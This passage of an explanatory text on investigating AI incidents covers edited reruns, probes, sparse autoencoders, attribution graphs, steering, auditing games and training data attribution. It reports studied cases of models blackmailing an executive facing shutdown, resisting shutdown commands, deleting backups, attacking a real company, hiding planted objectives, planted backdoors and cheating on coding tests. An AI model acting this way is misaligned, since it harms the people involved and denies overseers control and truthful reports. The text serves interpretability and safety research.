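2. Change one thing, such as an instruction, a fact in a tool's output or a sentence in the chain of thought.
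3. Run the model many times from that point, both with and without the change.
4. Grade what the model did separately from what it wrote about its reasons.
5. Repeat the test with a neutral edit of similar length and style in the same place.

In the backup example, suppose the agent deletes the files in 60 of 100 reruns of the original record, in 50 of 100 when a tool's output also gives the time of the last disk check, and in 20 of 100 when the output instead adds that these are the only copies. The fact about the copies then accounts for a drop of 30 percentage points (from 50 to 20), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 43.

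When the harmful action takes several steps, the rerun has to continue beyond the next reply. Anthropic had another Claude model imitate the tools' outputs for these reruns. This avoids touching real systems, but the imitated outputs may differ from real ones in ways that affect the model being tested.

The same procedure can test a reason that appears in the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which a model learns from a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and ran the model 100 times from each sentence. Models often repeat a deleted idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed out.

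Some chains of thought contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These took about one to four rounds to remove, fewer than any other kind of sentence, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The divergence between the outcomes with and without the idea was 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a change in the blackmail rate from 50 to 54 percent gives a divergence of about 0.003, using natural logarithms. Sentences that laid out the blackmail plan had a larger effect.

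The reruns show that the statements about survival mattered little, though someone who only read the text might have concluded that the models acted to survive. The reruns don't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because deleting a sentence doesn't remove whatever in the model or its input produced it.

### What can go wrong with edited reruns

An edit may fail because it looks out of place. Macar and colleagues added sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns to chains of thought that led to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had little effect on the blackmail rate. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled many continuations from the model itself and chose one with the intended meaning. Some of these edits stopped the blackmail entirely. So if a handwritten edit changes nothing, the investigator can't conclude that the idea it expresses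 is unimportant.

Models can sometimes detect that they did not write a passage. When Lindsey put the irrelevant word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, the model later described it as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended, which shows that a model's claim to have meant something can be false. An investigator should check whether the model comments on an edit in any of the reruns, and report the runs where it does separately.

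Earlier misconduct in the record can also keep the behaviour going. If an agent has already broken into two systems by the point where the record is cut, it may break into a third partly because its input shows the first two break-ins. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its reruns, and found with Claude Mythos 5 that a reminder of the rules had much less effect after three more turns. To check for this effect, the investigator can cut the record before the first harmful action or rebuild the scenario from the start.

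Investigators usually need automatic graders for so many runs, and the choice of grader can change the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three graders to the same 10,276 cases from the hint study. A search for set phrases gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4 percent. The rate was 82.6 percent when a panel of three language models also graded the cases in which the search found nothing. A single model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7 percent. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the 12 tested models, ranked first with the search and panel combined and seventh with Claude.

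The graders disagreed most about the professor's opinion, where the combined method counted 97.3 percent of cases as faithful and Claude counted 53.9 percent. They agreed in 56.5 percent of these cases, barely more than the 53.7 percent expected by chance at those rates. They differed mostly because they used different standards: the phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude looked for signs that the opinion was a reason for the answer.

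Anthropic places more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader. If a grader misses a fifth of harmful actions in every condition, true rates of 50 percent before an edit and 20 percent after it are measured as 40 and 16 percent, and the measured reduction is still 60 percent. The comparison fails if the edit changes the grader's errors. For example, adding evidence that a system is real may increase the expressions of doubt in a model's output while the attack continues, and a grader might misclassify that output as a refusal. The investigator should therefore check a sample from each condition by hand.

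### Separating three explanations

Edited reruns are most useful when rival explanations predict different results. A system may do harm because it misread its instructions, held a false belief about the situation, or was indifferent to the harm. The table shows how three edits should affect the harmful action under each explanation.

| Explanation | Instructions clarified | Facts made plain | Permitted way to stop offered |
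|---|---|---|---|
| The system misread its instructions and took the action to be allowed or required | The action mostly stops | Little change, unless the facts also show what the instructions meant | The action becomes rarer if the offer shows that stopping is acceptable |
| The system held a false belief, such as that a real server was simulated | Little change if the rule covers only real servers | The action mostly stops | Little change, because the system has no reason to stop |
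| The system was indifferent to harm | Only what the instructions explicitly forbid stops | The stated beliefs may change, but the action continues | Little change if stopping means giving up the task |

Clarifying the instructions is not enough to distinguish a system that misread them from an indifferent one, because an indifferent system may still obey an explicit ban. The investigator can ban one harmful route and leave open another that clearly goes against the ban's purpose. A system that had only misread its instructions should avoid both routes, while an indifferent one is likely to take the route left open.

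The first explanation fairly closely fits the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company during a hacking exercise. In its chain of thought, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was closer to indifference in some reruns, where stronger evidence that the system was real changed its stated beliefs but not its actions.

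The third edit matters because some systems have no acceptable way to stop a task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. If a working stop command prevents such behaviour in reruns, the lack of one contributed to the incident, even if there were other causes.

### The shutdown experiments

A dispute over whether models resist shutdown shows how much these edits can settle. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had 13 models solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88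 to 95 percent of runs.

The models might have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves, or because they had also been told to solve the problems and nothing said which instruction took priority. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5, 2 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Grok 4. When the prompt added that this applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67 percent. It dropped to 2 percent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

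Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, tested the two explanations in 2025 in a similar environment, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately ran the command that would shut it down. If it tried to save its answers first, the run counted as a failure. This measure is stricter than Palisade's, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

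| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The last two conditions are the most informative, because a strong drive for self-preservation should have caused more resistance when the model faced being wiped and replaced, and some resistance even after the task was done. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in more than 500 runs. Gemini's chains of thought typically cited the need to finish the task or save its progress as the reason for not complying. They often also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

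The clarified prompt both gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. The models may also have treated the threat as unreal, and they could have a preference for staying on that is too weak to override clear instructions.

Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive and agreed that the models were largely trying to complete their task. It added that telling models shutdown took priority had not eliminated resistance in every one it tested. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their environment, it worked less well than their own, so the exact wording matters.

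Other critics argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the main concern, because shutdown would interfere with almost any goal. On this view, clear instructions can override the behaviour in one setting without removing the reasoning behind it. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a model whose goals can be limited by instructions is much less dangerous than one with a lasting goal of its own. Thorstad adds that the task was harmless and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model, so the results are weak evidence about what models would do when more is at stake.

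A conflict with an assigned task also doesn't explain every case. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, who designed the blackmail scenario, found that most models still blackmailed the executive when they had no assigned goal and the replacement model had the same priorities. Those models may have cared about survival, distrusted the executive or reasoned badly about the company's interests. Testing each possibility requires a different edit to the scenario, such as removing the affair or giving the model good reason to trust the replacement.

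## Reading internal representations and intervening on them

Rerunning a model with edited inputs shows how its behaviour changes, but not what happens inside the model to produce that behaviour. An investigator who has the weights can also read the activations from the harmful run, and can change them to see whether the model takes the harmful action less often.

Suppose the agent that deleted the company's backups had represented them as test copies. An investigator could make three claims about this representation. It was *present* if the investigator can read it from the activations. The model *uses* it if changing it alters what the model does in at least some situations. It *caused this deletion* if changing it just before the deletion alters how often the deletion happens. Reading the activations can establish only the first claim, so the investigator has to intervene on the representation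 to establish the other two.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* turns an activation into a score for one property. To build one, the investigator might collect 500 records in which a server is real and 500 in which it is simulated, and save the activation *h* from the same layer for each. Training then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·h* + *b* is positive for real servers and negative for simulated ones. Running the probe on every token of a long record takes little compute, but the probe measures only the property that the investigator thought to label.

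Probes can also fit meaningless labels. If an activation has *d* numbers, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on *d* + 1 activations, except in special cases such as three points on a line. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe could therefore perfectly fit labels assigned to 1,000 activations by coin flip. It would do no better than chance on new activations, so the investigator should test a probe on examples it was not trained on.

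That check is not always enough. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A small neural network used as a probe learned these labels almost as well as it learned real parts of speech, because it could memorise the words. Linear probes did much worse on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed subtracting a probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on real ones, which shows how much of its success comes from the property itself.

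A probe can also learn a shortcut. If the records with real servers are longer, the probe may detect length. The investigator can check for this by testing the probe on matched texts that differ only in whether the server is real. Even a probe that passes this test may detect information that the model encodes but does not use.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels, so it can bring up a property that nobody thought to look for. It turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

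*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), *ĥ* = *W*₍d₎*f* + *b*₍d₎

Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Each column of *W*₍d₎ is one feature's direction. Training usually keeps these directions at length 1, since otherwise the network could make the penalty very small by using tiny strengths with very long directions.

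The penalty affects which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" along two perpendicular directions, and the activation for a red square is (1, 1). Two separate features would each have strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" feature along (0.71, 0.71) would rebuild the same activation with strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If the two properties usually occur together in the training text, the autoencoder may learn the combined feature, even though the model represents them separately.

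A person or another model names each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that such a name may stop fitting when the data change. For example, a feature named "test environment" because of web pages about software testing may respond to something else in an agent's record.

In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, so a feature can respond to one specific word even though the network has learned nothing. This is a serious objection to using those scores as evidence of what a model has learned. It is weaker for features that researchers have tested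 by steering, such as the persona features behind emergent misalignment, because changing those features changed the model's behavior.

The other problem is that simpler methods often work as well. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, and found that the sparse autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage. Defenders reply that sparse autoencoders are meant for finding unknown properties, while a probe needs a known one. This suggests that an investigator could use a sparse autoencoder to find a candidate property, then measure it using a probe and labelled examples.

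### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a diagram that estimates which features contributed to one output on one prompt. Each link shows a feature's estimated contribution to a later feature or to the output. This estimate is the feature's strength multiplied by a gradient, which measures how much the later feature or the output would change if the earlier feature rose slightly.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to examine a misreported result. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so an investigator who saw only the text might have suspected a plan to deceive. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active before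 the tool call, and it contributed more to the final answer than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on it.

The contributions are estimates, and they can be badly wrong when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose an output is the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two features, both equal to 1. A slight change in either leaves the output at 1, so the gradients are zero and so are both estimated contributions. Removing both features lowers the output to 0, but removing only one changes nothing, so the investigator has to test combinations, as with correlated cues in the input.

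A graph also describes only one output in one context, and it leaves out anything that the underlying features fail to capture.

### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary English. It consists of two language models, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation *h* and writes a description *z*, which is a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate.

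The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. Their finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means 30 percent of the variation is missing from the reconstruction, and possibly from the description too.

The objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable. Before the main training, the verbaliser learned from summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had been asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. If a description reads like a train of thought, that may be partly because of these summaries. To test whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into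 French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Invented details are a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Such false claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims were more often true when they concerned a text's general theme rather than its details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input by comparing them with the text, but they cannot check claims about the model's beliefs this way.

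Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested indirectly whether descriptions could reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 took a situation for a test even when it hadn't written that. They described 50 random tokens from each record and counted the record if any description referred to a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5 percent for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate.

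An investigator can use the rate to compare an incident with matched records, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested, so it can't show that the model was, say, 20 percent sure. In a blackmail evaluation, the descriptions showed fewer signs of this belief than the model's own text did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of several thousand.

Descriptions are most useful for suggesting explanations to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies, and they later found such examples. This supports the explanation,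 but only retraining without those examples would show how much they mattered.

The method generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. An agent's record can be hundreds of times longer than that, so the investigator has to choose which parts to describe. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model works almost as well on lightly fine-tuned descendants, so comparing versions of a model may take less compute than it seems.

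A verbaliser is a language model and may infer more than the activation contains. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a useful control. When it studies properties such as the native language of an essay's writer, it also asks the model directly, in 32 different wordings, to check that the verbaliser's descriptions reveal something the model can't or won't state.

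### Removal and steering

The investigator tests whether a model uses a representation by removing or strengthening it and then continuing the model's computation. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and a feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

1. The feature's reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.
2. The part of the activation along the feature is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
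3. Subtracting that part leaves (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).
4. The new reading is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

*Steering* adds a chosen amount instead. Adding 1.5 times the direction to the original activation gives (2.9, 2.2) and a reading of 3.5.

Removing one feature can change the readings of others. A feature along (1, 0) overlaps with the removed direction, so its reading falls from 2 to 0.8. A feature along (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the removed direction, so its reading stays at 1.0. If a harmful action stops after a removal, the cause may therefore be an overlapping feature rather than the removed one.

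Any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour, so the investigator also needs to disturb the model by the same amount in random directions, as a control. Suppose an activation has 10,000 numbers and a length of 100, and its reading along the suspected feature is 20. Its reading along a random direction is typically about 100 ÷ √10,000 = 1, so removing that reading changes the activation only a twentieth as much as removing the feature. A fair control subtracts 20 along the random direction. Removing other real features of similar strength is a harder test, since a model may be insensitive to most random directions.

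As another control, the investigator applies the same removal to a matched record in which the feature should not matter, such as one where the agent deletes files it clearly has permission to delete. If the agent stops deleting those files too, the removal has probably interfered with deletion in general.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of activations to steer a model. A prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited descriptions of the activation at one token in the prompt, changing "reward" to "penalty". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's activation at that token. This made odd answers much more common, and adding a random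 direction had less effect.

This is evidence that the represented reward caused the even numbers, because the researchers kept the prompt the same and changed only that representation. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model. In a similar experiment on planned rhymes, steering worked only about half the time.

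If removing a direction changes nothing, that is weaker evidence, because later layers may rebuild the feature from other information, the investigator may have chosen the wrong layer, or the direction may capture only part of what the model represents.

### Representations a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines how the concepts a model could put into words differ from the rest of its activations. It introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activation, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by this average, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose words, gives a score for every token in the model's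 vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

When the model processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high on the list in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's readings for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5.

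The researchers also compared these words with the wider representation of the same concept. For each unstated step, such as a country, they averaged the activations from texts that implied it to get a direction like a probe's. They split this direction into a part built from a few J-lens words, which usually accounted for 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Exchanging the J-lens part changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions, and exchanging the remainder changed it in 28 percent. The remainder's figure fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the J-lens readings at their original values. Most of what a probe measures may therefore have little influence on the answer.

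Another experiment shows that a model can represent something without using it for every task. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name the language, it answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The model therefore used this representation for some tasks and did the others another way, although "Spanish" was equally readable in all of them. These results held across eight passages.

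If the lens shows "fraud" just before a harmful action, an investigator could easily conclude that this representation influenced the action, but it may have had no effect. An investigator could also wrongly rule out a harmful behaviour because the lens doesn't show it. The study's results suggest that a well-practised harmful behaviour could run without appearing in the lens at all.

In a version of the blackmail scenario, the researchers tested whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognized the scenario as a test. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words that indicate a test, such as "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell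 from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

If the removal made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in that group would be about 1 in 10,000, although the runs came from only six prompts and so were not fully independent. Recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one, since the model still declined in 93 percent of runs.

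The lens also picked up signs of earlier training. In models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, it showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. It already showed these words after the models were trained on documents describing the cheating, before reinforcement learning taught them to cheat. The words may therefore come from training documents about a behaviour, so an investigator should not treat them as proof of intent in a particular action.

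The output is only a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and the relations between concepts are missing. For example, the list might include "delete" and "backups" whether the agent represents "never delete the backups" or "delete the backups".

Some outside checks have been less favourable. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a small model from 2019. A comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a test in which the lens scored 0.746 at detecting a hidden property, and a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. So it's unclear how much the lens adds to a careful reading of the record. Investigators will learn most from the lens when they follow its readings with an intervention.

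### Blind tests with a planted objective

In most of these studies, the researchers already knew or suspected what they were looking for. An *auditing game* is a stricter test. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or objective, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated, and three found this hidden objective. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model. Four teams are too few to determine how much each kind of access contributed.

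In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russian interests in policy discussions or writing code only to pass the tests. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool at a time. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

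| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the model's reply, with many automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the auditor writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
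| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with some behaviours. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 when it could dictate the start of the model's replies.

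A tool could produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. When a model wrote code only to pass tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty also made them claim faults they did not have, which wasted the auditor's time. A more capable auditor might use the same evidence better.

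The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When models had learned it from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession, tools that read or changed activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With stronger training against confession, these tools made the auditor slightly less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviour planted by such narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges gradually, so real cases could be harder to audit.

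An incident investigator usually knows what the model did and needs to find out why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test closer to this. They used a version of Marks and colleagues' model that had been trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. The model had then learned to act on 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded only if it established that the model had learned that these behaviors exploited errors in its scoring.

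Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this cause without access to the training data. They typically noticed an odd habit, such as the chocolate, and then found descriptions that linked it to known reward-model biases. The autoencoder's training text did not include the invented documents, but the autoencoder had started as a copy of the model trained on them. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help; they revealed features for individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

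The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model detected the concept of reward-model biases, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through detected only particular habits. An investigator who examined only the later layer could have concluded that the model had no concept of reward-model biases.

The J-lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model with this objective, even on unrelated questions, but never in a comparison model without it. The researchers knew which two words to count, so the test was not blind.

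Access to training data still helped a lot, but more data did not always make the cause easier to find. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data did worse, because they expected the cause to be in that data and mostly searched there.

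## Tracing behaviour to training examples

For an investigator who has the training data, *training data attribution* is a better way to search it than guessing at keywords. It scores each training example for its connection to a particular output, such as the command an agent used to delete a company's backups. There are three kinds of connection, and each requires a different method.

| Question | Method | What a high score indicates |
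|---|---|---|
| Which examples contain the output's text? | Text search | The example and the output share a string of words |
| Which examples resemble the output inside the model? | Comparing activations | The model represents the two in a similar way |
| Which examples would change the behaviour if the developer removed them? | Influence estimates | Training without the example should make the output less likely |

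For the deleted backups, the answers could all differ. A text search might find thousands of web pages that explain the command, and comparing activations might find coding tasks in which someone frees up disk space. Removing either group from the training data might not change the agent's behaviour. The agent might instead have become destructive because of a few hundred scored attempts in which it earned full marks after deleting files nobody had asked it to touch.

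### Searching for the output's text

Text search can cover an entire training set if somebody has indexed it in advance. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose public training data contains about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that starts there. A search can therefore find any phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps because 2⁴² is about 4.4 trillion.

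OLMoTrace works through a model's reply as follows:

1. From each position in the reply, it finds the longest passage that occurs word for word in the training data, and discards passages that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the passages made up of the rarest tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword-matching score.

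Tracing a reply of about 450 tokens to matching text in the training data takes 4.5 seconds on average. In one case, a calculation in a model's correct answer to a maths competition problem appeared word for word in its post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. A model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other documents, and an example can shape behaviour without sharing any words with the output. Small changes in wording also make the source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. For pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each renamed variable breaks the match into short fragments that many documents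 share.

### Comparing examples inside the model

Two texts with no words in common can still produce similar activations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use this in a method called representation gradient tracing, or RepT. For each example, they take two lists of numbers from one layer:

- the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the reply, which indicates how the activation would have to change to make that reply more likely

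They join the two lists into one, do the same for the harmful output, and rank the training examples by cosine similarity to it.

The researchers tested RepT by mixing a small set of bad examples into ordinary fine-tuning data for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some complied with harmful requests, and others planted a *backdoor*, a trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour. The table gives the percentage of bad examples among the 100 examples that each method ranked highest. LESS compares compressed parameter gradients, and the influence function is derived below.

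| Model | Planted examples | Influence function | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Harmful replies | 5.6 | 42.5 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Backdoor | 5.3 | 8.5 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful replies | 9.8 | 55.6 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Backdoor | 5.4 | 9.8 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmful replies | 22.5 | 45.3 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | Backdoor | 3.1 | 4.9 | 100 |

These scores are impressive, but the test suits a method based on resemblance because the rest of the data was harmless, so the planted examples were probably the only ones that looked like the harmful outputs. In the subliminal learning experiments, number sequences passed on a preference for owls. A similarity search for text about owls could easily miss those sequences.

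Vetter and colleagues searched for pretraining documents connected with 23 of the persona features behind emergent misalignment. Because the developers of the four models had not published their pretraining data, they used a million web documents from an open dataset as a stand-in, divided equally among 24 topics. For each feature, they averaged its activation over each document and examined the 1,000 documents with the highest averages. Many were about fictional villains, domination or coercive control. Features for sarcasm were most active on documents that had very different subjects but shared a mocking tone.

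The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Training on the raw text strengthened the matching feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the documents were relevant to the features. Misalignment was harder to produce. When the researchers rewrote the documents for three of the features as replies, keeping the original content and tone, the most misaligned model gave misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time and was incoherent 32 percent of the time.

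When GPT-4o mini instead wrote new requests and replies based on the documents, the rate reached 10.4 percent in Gemma 3, and slightly under 10 percent of answers were incoherent. With the same model and settings, requests and replies based on random documents gave a rate of 4.0 percent. The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but only when the examples had a suitable form.

It is still unknown whether such documents created the features. A feature can be highly active on a document that the model never trained on. Vetter and colleagues point out that adding or removing such documents during pretraining would test this directly, but they could not afford to do so.

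### Deriving the influence function

Retraining the model without an example would show directly what difference the example made, but doing this for each of a billion examples would take too much computation. An *influence function* uses the finished model to estimate the result without retraining.

Let *L*(*z*) be the loss on training example *z*, and let *f* be a number that describes the behaviour. In the backup case, *f* could be the log-probability that the model assigns to the deletion command, given the record up to that point. Training on *n* examples has found the parameters that minimise their mean loss.

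1. Add a small extra weight ε to example *z*. At the new minimum, the gradient of the mean loss plus ε∇*L*(*z*) equals zero.
2. At the old minimum, the gradient of the mean loss was zero. After a small change Δθ in the parameters, it is about *H*Δθ. Here *H* is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the mean loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. So *H*Δθ ≈ −ε∇*L*(*z*), which gives Δθ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
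4. Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the mean, so removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*n*. The parameters then change by about (1/*n*)*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
5. Multiplying by the gradient of *f* gives the change in the behaviour:

Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) · ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

If the result for the deletion command is −0.1, removing the example should make the command about 10 percent less likely. Many papers report the effect of adding weight to an example instead of removing it, which reverses the sign.

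The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − *x*)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so *H* = 1, and the gradient for an example *x* is 4 − *x*. If *f* is θ, the formula gives a change of ¼ × (4 − 10) = −1.5 when 10 is removed. Removing 10 actually lowers the mean from 4 to 2, a change of −2.

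| Number removed | Predicted change in the mean | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

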